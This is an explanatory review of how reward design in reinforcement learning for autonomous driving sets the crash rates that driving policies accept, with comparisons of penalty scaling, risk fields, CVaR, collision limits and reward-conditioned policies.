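A designer can work backwards from a crash rate to a penalty. The comparison with LeTS-Drive implies that the drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 kilometres. To match that rate, a reward that gives 1 for arriving would need a collision penalty of about 200 for trips of 10 kilometres, but about 25,000 for scenes of 80 metres, because the car earns a full point for every 80 metres it drives. Matching a sober teenager would take a penalty 37 times as large. A penalty copied from a benchmark with short scenes to one with long routes therefore corresponds to a much lower crash rate per kilometre.

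Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing everything in money. Economists already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per life in 2020. Suppose that a 10-kilometre trip is worth $20 to the passenger and that the only possible accident kills one person. Trips then break even at one fatal crash per 580,000 trips, or one per 5.8 million kilometres.

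American drivers have a fatal crash about once every 160 million kilometres, so the break-even rate under even this reward is nearly 30 times theirs. The crash penalty isn't necessarily wrong, though. People avoid crashes whenever that is easy, which it usually is, rather than taking risks up to the point where the trip stops being worthwhile.

### Why trained policies crash less than their reward accepts

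Trained policies also crash less often than their reward accepts. Cornelisse and colleagues used a reward that accepts collisions in 50 per cent of drives, but their policies caused collisions in about 2 per cent or fewer when driving among replayed human drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues' policies, trained with BehaviorBench's simple reward, had at-fault collisions in only 4 per cent of interactive scenes, even among IDM cars.

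The indifference point covers only the choice between driving and not driving at all, but a policy can learn many ways of driving during training. If braking a little earlier prevents a crash and the car still arrives in time, the return rises by 1 + C, however small C is. As with the stopped van, the best policy without discounting would avoid every crash it could avoid by waiting, even if the penalty were tiny.

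The policy has a reason to take risks only when caution would stop it from arriving. Over many drives, the average return is

J = share of drives that arrive − C × share that crash

so an extra crash is worthwhile only if it comes with more than C extra arrivals. The two best drivers in BehaviorBench illustrate this. In every 100 interactive scenes, PPO reached 3.5 more goals than the hybrid planner but caused 3.2 more collisions. With a penalty of 1.5, those collisions cost 4.8 points, more than the extra goals earned. The reward thus favours the hybrid, although it would also rank a car that crashed in 39 drives out of 100 and arrived in the other 61 above one that stayed parked.

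For the same reason, changing the penalty can have little effect on the collision rate. Distelzweig and colleagues cut the fixed part of a collision penalty from 3 to 0.3. If we count only the reward terms for collisions and arrival, this raised the acceptable crash probability at 10 m/s from 20 to 43 per cent. The at-fault collision rate rose by only 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

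A lenient reward becomes dangerous when every way of making the trip is risky. Knox and colleagues point out that people sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather. If fog or ice raised the chance of a crash to 35 per cent on every route, a policy that maximised BehaviorBench's simple reward at 10 m/s would still set off. Tests in ordinary conditions would not reveal this, because the same policy could have an excellent record whenever safe driving was possible.

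### Would a heavy penalty teach the car not to move?

One argument for lenient rewards is that a new policy crashes almost every time it drives. With a collision penalty of 25,000, driving scores higher than staying parked only if the car arrives safely in more than 99.996 per cent of drives. A new policy falls far short of that, so the algorithm correctly learns to keep the car parked. The car then gets no practice and never becomes good enough to drive.

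Designers have probably chosen many lenient penalties for this reason. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues that they had adjusted their reward weights or terms by hand until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. A team whose car stays still will naturally try a smaller penalty. The chosen penalty then depends partly on the algorithm and on how long the team was willing to train, neither of which reflects how bad a crash is.

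Knox and colleagues accept that a car can get stuck like this, but they offer two ways to avoid it. The first is to begin with a policy that can already drive reasonably well. The second is to start with a small collision penalty and raise it to the value the designer wants as the policy improves. A fixed penalty low enough for an untrained policy to learn under would be too weak for a skilled one. If the penalty reaches its final value before training ends, starting with a lower one doesn't change which policy is best under the final reward.

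In principle this answers the objection, but Knox and colleagues left it for others to test. Very large penalties also cause a statistical problem that increasing them gradually doesn't remove. If a policy crashes once in 10,000 drives and each crash subtracts 25,000 points, the standard deviation of the return is about 250 points, while arriving earns only 1 point. Measuring the average return to within a tenth of a point would take more than six million drives. A fast simulator can supply them, but the algorithm has to detect differences this small repeatedly as the policy changes.

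### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

The choice between a crash and a parked car is a single comparison. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, extends the idea to as many pairs of drives as people are willing to judge. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, describe how it works. A person looks at two trajectories and picks the better one. The reward function ranks the same two by their returns, with whatever discount the designer has chosen. Over all the pairs,

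TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X the number that only the reward scores as a tie, and Y the number that only the person does. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. If the two agree on eight pairs out of ten, disagree on one, and the reward ties on the last, TAC is 7/√90, or 0.74.

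Muslimani and colleagues first tested whether seeing the TAC helps people design rewards. Eleven specialists set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game. Six of them saw the TAC for their rewards, and five didn't. Policies trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the second group's. With so few participants, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

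They then had a computer choose the weights. TAC jumps whenever a pair changes order, which makes it hard to optimise, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation, Soft-TAC:

Soft-TAC = average of y·tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how sharply the function responds to a difference in returns. Cross-entropy, the usual alternative, penalises a wrongly ordered pair more as the gap in returns grows. Soft-TAC's penalty levels off, so a few pairs that the reward can't fit have less influence on the weights.

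Muslimani and colleagues used the racing game Gran Turismo 7 for a driving test. They collected 79 races and ranked 118 pairs from most aggressive to most timid, based on collisions, overtaking attempts and time off the track. The computer learned the weights for overtaking and collisions, once with aggressive driving preferred and once with timid driving. All other weights stayed fixed.

| | Overtaking weight | Collision weight |
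|---|---|---|
| Default reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 2.7 | near 0 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 1.4 | near 0 |
| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 |

Muslimani and colleagues trained new policies on these rewards and had each one start last in a three-lap race against 19 of the game's own drivers. With the Soft-TAC weights, the aggressive policies collided, left the track and tried to overtake more often than the timid ones, and they finished in better positions. Some of this contrast arises because the researchers tested the versions that best showed the intended style, such as the aggressive ones with the most collisions.

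The aggressive policies, which were trained without the collision penalty, had more collisions and left the track more often than policies trained with the default reward, but they didn't make significantly more overtaking attempts or finish significantly higher. Muslimani and colleagues explain that contact can send a car into a spin and that cutting corners can slow it down. The timid policies had fewer collisions than the default policies but finished in worse positions.

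TAC is good for finding rewards that rank drives in the wrong order, but it is little help in determining how many crashes a reward accepts. Rewards with collision penalties of 1 and 25,000 both rank arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last. Both therefore have a perfect TAC on those three drives, although the first accepts a crash in half of all drives and the second in one out of 25,000.

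The racing results show the same gap in practice. The two methods learned from the same 118 rankings of timid driving, but their collision weights differ by a factor of three. In a separate experiment on fast laps, they learned progress weights of 7.0 and 0.5 from one set of 1,429 rankings. People could narrow the range by comparing longer records, such as a year of commuting with one crash and a year without a car.

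## Which changes in training make a policy take fewer risks?

Changing the size of a collision penalty may have little effect on the collision rate, but researchers have tried other ways to make a policy more careful. They have penalised the car for coming too close to others, trained the policy on its worst outcomes instead of its average one, set a limit on collisions, or changed how a crash affects the rest of the drive. In the experiments below, they trained a separate policy for each setting and compared the policies on the same measures.

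### Penalties before contact

The policy receives a collision penalty at the moment of contact, but the decision that caused the crash may have come several seconds earlier. The training algorithm needs many crashes to identify which earlier actions to avoid. A penalty for driving too close provides feedback sooner after the decision.

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm and colleagues surround each vehicle and obstacle with a risk field, a penalty that is highest at contact and shrinks with distance:

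penalty = 1 / [1 + (g₁/r₁)^m + (g₂/r₂)^n]⁴

Here g₁ is the lengthwise gap to the other vehicle, g₂ is the sideways gap, and r₁ and r₂ are the clearances the designer wants. The exponents m and n are 2 or 4, depending on which direction matters more. A negative gap, as between two cars side by side, must count as zero for the formula to make sense. The penalty is 1 at contact. With m = 4, the penalty directly behind another car is 0.78 at half the desired clearance and 0.06 at the full clearance. Points with the same penalty form a rough ellipse around the vehicle.

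They average two versions of this penalty. One uses fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. The other takes its clearances from the stopping distances in RSS, so the ellipse stretches as the car speeds up. With their settings, the clearance in front of a stationary obstacle is 2.7 metres at 2 m/s and 9.7 metres at 6 m/s, the car's top speed. For vehicles on crossing paths, a penalty based on TTC replaces the speed-dependent ellipse. It starts when TTC falls below 7 seconds and reaches its maximum at 0.7 seconds. At each step only the most dangerous road user counts, and the full penalty cancels the reward for driving at top speed.

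Abouelazm and colleagues tested policies trained with one of three rewards at CARLA intersections that had no traffic lights and did not appear in training. The first reward covered progress and traffic rules. The second added lane-keeping, a target speed and comfort, and the third also added the risk field. All three deducted 25 to 50 points for a collision, depending on speed, and 50 for leaving the road. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

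| | Progress and rules | Plus lane-keeping and comfort | Plus risk field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density 0.5: collisions | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| Density 0.5: left the road | 23.2% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| Density 0.5: arrived | 34.2% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
| Density 0.5: mean speed | 2.75 m/s | 3.26 m/s | 3.47 m/s |
| Density 0.75: collisions | 55.6% | 53.9% | 30.5% |
| Density 0.75: left the road | 17.7% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
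| Density 0.75: arrived | 26.6% | 45.5% | 60.6% |
| Density 0.75: mean speed | 2.59 m/s | 3.13 m/s | 3.11 m/s |
| Density 1.0: collisions | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Density 1.0: left the road | 16.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Density 1.0: arrived | 21.2% | 36.3% | 48.4% |
| Density 1.0: mean speed | 2.42 m/s | 2.91 m/s | 2.78 m/s |

In the densest traffic, among drives that stayed on the road, the collision rate falls from 74 to 63 per cent with lane-keeping and comfort, and to 44 per cent with the risk field. Across all drives, lane-keeping and comfort seem to make no difference to collisions, but cars that leave the road distort this rate because they can't hit anything afterwards.

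The risk field also replaced some collisions with road departures. At density 0.5, it prevented 16 collisions per 100 drives, but 7 more cars left the road. At density 1.0, it prevented 24 collisions, but 13 more cars left the road. Counting only collisions therefore makes the improvement look about twice as large as it was.

The small rewards at each step explain the extra road exits better than the penalties for leaving the road (50 points) and crashing (about 42 points at 4 m/s), which did not favour leaving. When the car passes a stationary obstacle, widening the gap from 25 centimetres to a metre reduces the fixed half of the risk penalty by about 0.39 points per step, while moving 75 centimetres off-centre in a 3.5-metre lane loses about 0.03. The policy therefore earns more reward by driving close to the edge of the road, where a small steering error takes the car over it. Abouelazm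 and colleagues call the extra exits a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the route, but "necessary" seems too strong because they gave the road edge no risk field of its own. A penalty for approaching the edge might prevent many of these exits.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, did penalise closeness to the edge, in a simple racing game. They raised this penalty from 1 to 200 and made smaller changes to the exploration bonus and the length of training drives. They then trained policies with three algorithms. Over 1,000 test drives, the policy trained with PPO left the track 721 times under the old reward and 5 times under the new one. With DDPG the count went from 771 to 769, and with DQN it was zero both times. The same change in reward can therefore transform one policy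 and leave another as it was, depending on the algorithm. (Even the longest-lasting policy survived less than four seconds per drive on average, so this wasn't much of a test of driving.)

### Training on the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share α of drives. If q(τ) is the return that a share τ of drives fall below, then

CVaR = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(τ) dτ

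CVaR is the ordinary average when α is 1 and the average of the worst tenth of outcomes when α is 0.1. Suppose that pulling out past a van earns 10 points in 98 per cent of cases and causes a crash that loses 10 in the other 2 per cent, while waiting always earns 8. Pulling out has the higher average, 9.6. But crashes make up a fifth of its worst tenth, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 6, and a policy that maximises CVaR at that level waits.

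As long as crashes are rarer than α, CVaR has the effect of dividing the crash probability by α. For a reward of 1 for arriving, −C for crashing and 0 for staying parked, the acceptable crash probability then becomes

α / (1 + C)

If a policy gains 1 point for arriving and loses 1 for crashing, its average reward stays positive until it crashes in half of its drives. If training instead uses the average of the worst 10 per cent of drives (α = 0.1), that limit falls to 5 per cent. Raising the crash penalty from 1 to 19 points under the ordinary average would give the same limit. On a real road the two changes can have different effects, because a policy's worst drives may include long delays as well as crashes.

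Maximising CVaR requires an estimate of how each action's returns are distributed, not just their average. Distributional reinforcement learning provides this by estimating, for example, 50 values that divide the possible returns into equally likely groups. The network learns each value through unequal penalties for overestimates and underestimates. For the value that should exceed only 10 per cent of outcomes, the penalty for an overestimate is nine times that for an underestimate of the same size, so the estimate settles near the bottom of the range. The car can then choose the action whose lowest values have the highest average.

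In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) trained a simulated 12-metre truck to cross junctions where obstacles hid some of the traffic. The truck had to give way, and the cars ignored it, which made collisions more common. The reward was 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision or a near miss. In sparse traffic, the policy with α at 1 approached at full speed unless it saw another vehicle. It crashed in 10.8 per cent of drives and took 15.8 seconds to cross. With α at 0.5, the truck slowed down until it could see, crashed in 0.1 per cent of drives and took 24.0 seconds.

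Hoel and colleagues varied α in smaller steps in dense traffic, with five training runs per setting and 1,000 test drives each. The last column shows the extra delay per collision prevented from one row to the next.

| α | Collisions | Crossing time | Delay per collision prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 33.0 s | |
| 0.75 | 1.0% | 34.2 s | 3 minutes |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s | 12 minutes |
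| 0.25 | 0.4% | 40.6 s | 30 minutes |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s | 37 minutes |

The lower rows are rough because the collision rates vary by 0.1 to 0.2 points between training runs. Preventing each further collision clearly takes more delay as the easily avoided ones disappear. Even so, preventing a crash is well worth 37 minutes of delay spread over 500 crossings.

Distributional learning provides part of its benefit even without a change in α. A standard DQN policy, which learns only average returns, crashed in 4.0 per cent of drives in the dense traffic. The distributional policy with α at 1 maximises the same average, but crashed in 1.7 per cent and took only 1.3 seconds longer. A rule added after training stopped the truck before the junction, if it still could, whenever the predicted returns varied too much. With one threshold, this gave the same 0.2 per cent collision rate as the most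 cautious training, but with a crossing time of 39.2 seconds instead of 45.0.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation*, Toadere (2025) compared three policies on a simulated motorway. The collision rate was 15.4 per cent for a policy that acted on the average of all its predicted returns, 8.7 per cent for one that used only the lowest 40 per cent, and 5.7 per cent for one that used only the lowest 10 per cent. The thesis doesn't report speed, but the average reward, which included a bonus for speed, hardly changed. But in traffic 1.5 times as dense as in training, all three policies crashed in more than 80 per cent of drives. On a road with six lanes instead of three, the policy that used the lowest 10 per cent had more collisions than the one that used the lowest 40 per cent (6.6 against 2.6 per cent).

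CVaR gives extra weight only to crashes that the network predicts. If a car has taken a dangerous shortcut five times without crashing, the network may estimate the crash probability as zero, and dividing that by α leaves it at zero. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) demonstrated this in a small driving task with a fixed dataset. A policy that maximised CVaR using the best estimate of the crash probability was unsafe until the data contained enough observations of the hazard. Another policy, which used the whole range of probabilities consistent with the data, never crashed.

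### A limit on collisions

A designer may find it easier to name a tolerable crash rate than a collision penalty. Constrained training asks for the highest return among the policies that stay within a limit:

maximise J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_C is the expected cost of a drive. If a collision has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and costs are not discounted, J_C is the probability of a crash. A limit of d = 0.05 then allows five crashes per 100 drives.

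The usual method turns the limit into a penalty that adjusts itself. The algorithm trains the policy to maximise J − λJ_C, where λ is a multiplier, and regularly updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, λ tends to rise while the policy breaks the limit and fall while the policy meets it. λ acts as the collision penalty C from the indifference-point calculations, but the algorithm finds its value. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which limits a vehicle's power use in the same way, presents this automatic adjustment as the main difference from a fixed reward weight. λ can settle at a different value for each vehicle and task.

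Training with a collision limit d does not reward the policy for reducing collisions below d. Once collisions drop below the limit, the penalty weight λ starts to fall, and the reward for risky shortcuts can outweigh the penalty again.

Discounting can also make the limit much looser than it looks. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), policies for crossing intersections have a limit of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99 per step. With each collision counted as 1, a crash 100 steps into the drive counts as only 0.37 after discounting. If every crash came at that point, a policy could crash in almost 14 per cent of drives and still satisfy the limit.

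In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared several objectives at a simulated four-way intersection without traffic lights. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. They counted a collision or a broken traffic rule as a violation, and a drive as stuck if the car ran out of time.

| | Violations | Stuck | Arrived | Mean speed |
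|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.1% | 3.5% | 75.4% | 8.5 m/s |
| SAC with a limit on violations | 12.4% | 13.1% | 74.5% | 7.6 m/s |
| Distributional SAC | 14.6% | 4.6% | 80.8% | 8.3 m/s |
| CVaR with a safety filter | 4.5% | 3.2% | 92.3% | 7.3 m/s |

With the limit, the policy had about nine fewer violations per 100 drives but got stuck about ten more times, so it arrived no more often than without it. Distributional SAC reduced violations by less, but most of the reduction was matched by more arrivals. The method in the last row, which Li, Yu and colleagues propose, was by far the safest, but not only because of CVaR. A safety filter corrected the car's steering and acceleration whenever it came too close to another vehicle or the road edge. Results also varied widely between training runs. The standard deviation of plain SAC's violation rate was 10.7 points, larger than the improvement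 from the limit.

The limit on collisions had a smaller effect in Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*. Across four simulated traffic scenarios, SAC crashed in an average of 12 per cent of drives without a limit and 10 per cent with one. The paper's own method crashed in 4 per cent. It limits the risk that a learned model predicts several steps ahead, instead of collisions, but it also adds adjustable safety margins and changes actions that look dangerous during the drive.

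It is unclear how much this slowed the car. Hu and colleagues combine success and speed into one score, with a weight of 0.8 on success and 0.2 on speed as a fraction of the maximum allowed. In one scenario, plain SAC has a score of 0.96 and a success rate of 0.79. By the published formula, the car would have had to average 1.6 times the maximum speed to get that score.

Hu and colleagues say constrained methods fail to eliminate crashes because crashes are rare. At a crash rate of 1 per cent, a batch of 100 drives has a 37 per cent chance of containing no crash. When that happens, the algorithm has no crash to learn from, and it lowers λ even though the policy is no safer. A risk field or a predicted risk avoids this problem because it produces a signal on nearly every drive.

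### What happens after a crash

Simulators commonly end a drive at the first collision. The algorithm then counts all later rewards as zero, so a car that crashes receives the penalty in the reward function and also loses all the rewards it would have received by driving on. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) calls this loss the hidden collision penalty.

The cars are a tenth of normal size and learn to race by practising on a track. After a collision, a separate controller backs the car away from the wall before it drives on. Training runs at 20 steps per second, and the reward at each step is a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second. The penalty for a collision is the car's full speed. At 3 m/s, the reward is 0.3 points per step and the penalty for hitting a wall is 3 points.

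With a discount factor of 0.99, driving on was worth about 26 points on a simulated copy of their track. If a crash ends the drive, the hidden penalty is almost nine times the one in the reward function. More generally, when the car resumes after k steps and earns nothing in the meantime, the extra cost of a crash is

(1 − γᵏ) × value of driving on

Ending the drive is like setting k to infinity. An algorithm can instead treat the interruption as a time-out and ignore the recovery, which sets k to zero. Honda and colleagues' method, ReBound, uses the actual recovery time, which averaged 38 steps, or about two seconds. A crash therefore loses the policy roughly 8 extra points.

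ReBound also centres the rewards by subtracting a running average from the reward at every step. When driving always resumes, this leaves the ranking of actions unchanged but makes their values easier to learn. Honda and colleagues tested the methods with and without centring. Each test drive lasted 25 seconds or until the first collision.

| | Extra cost of a crash, first track | Collisions, first track | Second track | Third track |
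|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery ignored | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recovery time counted | 8 | 50% | 97% | 93% |
| Recovery time counted, rewards centred (ReBound) | 8 | 3% | 30% | 33% |
| Crash ends the drive | 26 | 70% | 87% | 73% |

The explicit penalty was the same in every row. The policies that ignored recovery crashed in every test, and Honda and colleagues attribute their aggressive driving to how little they lost by crashing. But this loss alone did not determine caution. The policies in the last row had the most to lose from a crash, yet they crashed far more often than ReBound's, apparently because their task was harder to learn. When a crash ends the drive, the value of an action drops almost to zero just before contact. The network smoothed out this drop and so overestimated the value of driving very close to a crash. With ReBound, the drop is only about a third as deep, and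 the network estimated it more accurately.

Without centred rewards, counting the recovery time led to fewer collisions on one track and more on the other two, compared with ending the drive. The benefit also depended on the learning algorithm. When Honda and colleagues applied ReBound to SAC, the return rose on two tracks and fell on the third.

When a crash ends the drive, the policy loses the reward it would have earned by driving on. This hidden penalty grows during training because a skilled policy has more reward to lose than a beginner. Ending drives at a crash therefore has some of the effect of the gradually increasing penalty that Knox and colleagues suggested. It can also encourage crashing, since a car that is stuck behind an obstacle and losing points for the delay stops losing them if it crashes.

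It is unrealistic to assume that a full-size car on a public road can resume driving two seconds after a crash. Honda and colleagues assume the car can always recover, and leave crashes it can't recover from to future work.

### More cautious or more skilled?

Changes in training can reduce collisions without making the policy any more averse to them. For example, Khanzada and Kwon trained two policies in CARLA with the same reward, 1 for arriving without a collision and 0 for everything else. Both policies learned by practising inside a world model, a network that predicts what the car will observe next. For one policy, they also trained this network to match the world model of an earlier policy, which had learned from a much more detailed reward. On the training routes, the policy with this additional training had 0.41 collisions per kilometre and arrived in 92 per cent of drives, while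 the other had 25 collisions per kilometre and never arrived. Since the reward was identical, the policy with the better world model was more skilled, and nothing suggests that it valued safety more.

One way to separate skill from caution is to score both policies by the original reward. If the new policy scores higher, the original training missed a better way of driving, and the change helped at least partly by making learning easier. A lower score, with fewer collisions and slower progress, suggests that the new objective made the policy give up return for safety.

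| | Collisions | Progress | Return under the original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk field, density 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | arrivals 64% → 73% | 18 → 25 |
| CVaR with α at 0.5, sparse traffic | 10.8% → 0.1% | crossing time 15.8 s → 24.0 s | 3.4 → 2.9 |
| Limit on violations | 21.1% → 12.4% | stuck drives 3.5% → 13.1% | 61 → 28 |
| ReBound instead of ending the drive, first track | 70% → 3% | distance 27 m → 70 m | 53 → 140 |

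(The third row counts all violations. The returns in the first two rows are estimates from the published rates and speeds. The estimate for the risk field covers only the points for arriving, crashing and leaving the road. The one for CVaR leaves out near misses and assumes that crashes happen after 13 seconds. The distances in the last row are estimates from the returns.)

The truck's policy shows the clearest change in preference. Under Hoel and colleagues' reward, which is discounted by a factor of 0.95 per second, racing through the junction has a value of 3.4, compared with 2.9 for slowing down. Racing leads to a crash 10.8 per cent of the time, but the time it saves would make it the better choice up to a crash rate of about 16 per cent. With α at 0.5, crashes count double and the value of racing falls to 2.4, so slowing down becomes the better choice. In one example where the policy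 with α at 1 crashed, its network had predicted a small chance of a bad outcome, but the policy took the risk because doing so maximised the average return.

By contrast, the risk field and ReBound mostly seem to have made good driving easier to learn. The policy trained with the risk field did better even on the terms shared by the new and earlier rewards, and it drove slightly faster. ReBound's test drives ended at the first collision, as did the training drives of the policies it was compared with. The test score was therefore close to what those policies were trained to maximise, yet ReBound's policies scored more than twice as much.

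It is less clear whether the limit on violations made the policy more cautious. In standard traffic, the return fell by half and more cars got stuck, as one would expect from a more cautious policy. But the returns varied by about 30 points between drives or training runs, and in denser traffic the policy with the limit had a higher return than plain SAC (1 against −52) and arrived in more of its drives (68 per cent against 61).

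A gain from easier learning may be just as valuable to passengers as a gain from caution, and it takes less of their time. However, it doesn't lower the crash probability the policy will accept when fog or ice makes every route dangerous.

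## What happens when one policy is told to weigh the reward differently?

When researchers train a separate policy for each reward, some of the difference between the policies may come from randomness in training. A reward-conditioned policy avoids this problem because it is a single network that takes the reward weights as an input. Researchers can change one reward weight, keep everything else the same and see which metrics change.

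### How reward conditioning works

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built Gigaflow, the best-known system of this kind. At the start of every training drive, each car gets its own random reward weights. The collision weight, for example, ranges from 0 to 3. The car keeps its weights for the whole drive, and the network receives them at every step along with the positions of nearby cars and the shape of the road.

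Suppose that one car has drawn a collision weight of 0.2 and another 2.8, and that they hit each other at 10 m/s. The penalty is the weight plus a tenth of the speed, so one car loses 1.2 points and the other 3.8. The training algorithm then adjusts the same network on both experiences. Over many such drives, the network can learn to brake earlier when the collision input is high and to accept smaller gaps when it is low. In symbols, training maximises

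average over w of E[G_w(τ)]

where w is the full set of weights, G_w is the return calculated with those weights, and the policy chooses its actions with w in view. After training, researchers set the weights to whatever they like within the training range, and the network drives accordingly without learning anything further.

No car observes the weights of the others, so the policy has to cope with reckless drivers it can't identify in advance. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also had up to 5 per cent of the cars sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments. Training ran in 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on eight graphics cards. Most of that driving was uneventful, so the algorithm discarded the steps whose outcome was close to what the network had predicted,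 about 80 per cent of the total.

Other papers have since adopted the method. *TerraTransfer* (2026) also draws new weights for each car and drive, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) fixes the weights at a "careful-driver" setting when the policy is used after training.

### What the comparison can show

If the network has learned the best behaviour for every setting, raising a weight can never increase the thing it penalises. Let C be the expected number of collisions per drive and P the rest of the return, so that the total is P − wC. Suppose that behaviour A is best at weight w and behaviour B is best at a higher weight w′. Then

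P_A − wC_A ≥ P_B − wC_B

P_B − w′C_B ≥ P_A − w′C_A

and adding the two lines gives

(w′ − w)(C_A − C_B) ≥ 0

so B has no more collisions than A. If a test shows the opposite, then either the result is noise, the network hasn't learned both settings properly, or the test differs from training. It may use other traffic, for instance, or count only at-fault collisions when the reward penalised all of them. The inequality says nothing about how far the collision rate will fall, which is why experiments are needed.

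A single network can be more skilled at some settings than at others. In the conditioned policy that Distelzweig and colleagues trained for BehaviorBench, the cautious style sets seven of the ten inputs to the top of their training ranges. With independent random draws, all seven fall in the top tenth of their ranges once in ten million drives. Training lasted 100 billion steps, or about a billion drives, so the network had only about a hundred such drives to learn from, and its cautious driving depends heavily on what it learned at milder settings.

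In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the comparison tighter still. They took a policy trained the same way, returned the simulator to a moment shortly before a failure and let the car try again with different reward weights. The network outputs a probability for each action and the simulator picks one at random, so they reused the same random numbers in every attempt to keep luck from affecting the comparison. For example, if the random number is 0.7, and braking covers the range from 0 to 0.8 under cautious weights but only 0 to 0.3 under aggressive ones, only the cautious car brakes.

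In 41 per cent of the failures that Wei and colleagues searched, at least one of five styles completed the drive without creating a new or earlier crash for anyone else. When they repeated the chosen attempts with fresh random numbers, 88 per cent succeeded again. They used these attempts to train the policy further, but the same procedure could measure the effect of a single weight at a single moment.

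### Three driving styles

Distelzweig and colleagues defined three styles by fixing the inputs to their network:

| | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious | Training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 45 m/s | 20 m/s | 10 m/s | 5 to 50 |
| TTC threshold | 1 s | 3 s | 8 s | 0 to 10 |
| Collision weight | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Road-edge weight | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort weight | 0 | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0 to 0.033 |
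| Centring weight | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Alignment weight | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.00025 to 0.025 |

The styles also differ in two smaller weights, on reversing and on moving against the lane direction. The speed limit and the TTC threshold determine when a fixed penalty applies, and aren't multipliers. The car loses 0.1 points for each step above the limit, and another 0.1 for each step in which its TTC to the vehicle ahead is below the threshold. At ten steps per second, one second of speeding therefore cancels the one point the car earns for arriving.

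In interactive scenes with IDM traffic, the aggressive style had the most collisions, while the normal and cautious styles had equally few. In the recorded drives, aggressive cars overtake and tailgate each other, and cautious cars leave larger gaps. One cautious car reversed at a junction to make room for an aggressive car turning across its path.

The cautious car had far more comfort violations than the normal car, even though it has the highest comfort weight of the three. A violation is a step with acceleration above 3 m/s² or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, above 5 m/s³. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the extra violations to frequent braking for the low speed limit and constant adjustments to keep a wide gap.

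The reward makes this discomfort worthwhile. Suppose a cautious car starts at 15 m/s and has to slow to 10. If it brakes gently at 3 m/s², it spends about 17 steps above the limit and loses 1.7 points. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it spends 10 steps above the limit and loses 0.133 points in each, including the comfort penalty, for a total of 1.3, not counting the penalty for jerk. The harder braking therefore loses fewer points even with the comfort weight at its maximum, and an analyst who inferred a low comfort weight from the rough ride would be wrong.

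Wei and colleagues tested the normal style, a setting halfway to aggressive, and the aggressive style in the same 1,000 interactive scenes, each repeated with eight kinds of traffic. At-fault collisions rose in that order, as expected, from 3.75 to 4.03 to 4.38 per cent. The benchmark score rose much more, from 58.5 to 69.9, because the normal car's most common failure was running out of time. The 95 per cent interval for the rise in collisions between the normal and aggressive styles would be 0.0 to 1.2 points if all 8,000 drives in each test were independent. The increase is somewhat uncertain even in a test this large, because the repeated scenes mean the drives aren't independent.

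The order disappeared after the further training. Averaged over three training runs, the at-fault collision rate was 2.6 per cent with the normal weights, 1.8 per cent with weights halfway between normal and aggressive, and 1.9 per cent with the aggressive weights. The further training taught the network to copy successful attempts from any of the five styles whenever its inputs were set to normal. The inequality no longer applies because the normal setting no longer produces only the behaviour that the normal reward favours.

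### Changing one weight at a time

The three styles differ in almost every weight, so comparing them can't show which weight causes which effect. Distelzweig and colleagues also started from the normal style and changed one input at a time, again in the 1,000 interactive scenes with IDM traffic. "Misaligned" is the share of time the car's heading is at least 15 degrees off the lane direction.

| | At-fault collisions | Mean speed | Comfort violations per drive | Distance from centre line | Misaligned |
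|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal style | 3.7% | 8.95 m/s | 0.62 | 0.421 m | 10.0% |
| Speed limit 20 → 10 m/s | 3.6% | 6.72 m/s | 4.83 | 0.391 m | 9.9% |
| Collision weight 3 → 0.3 | 4.9% | 9.16 m/s | 0.47 | 0.434 m | 9.8% |
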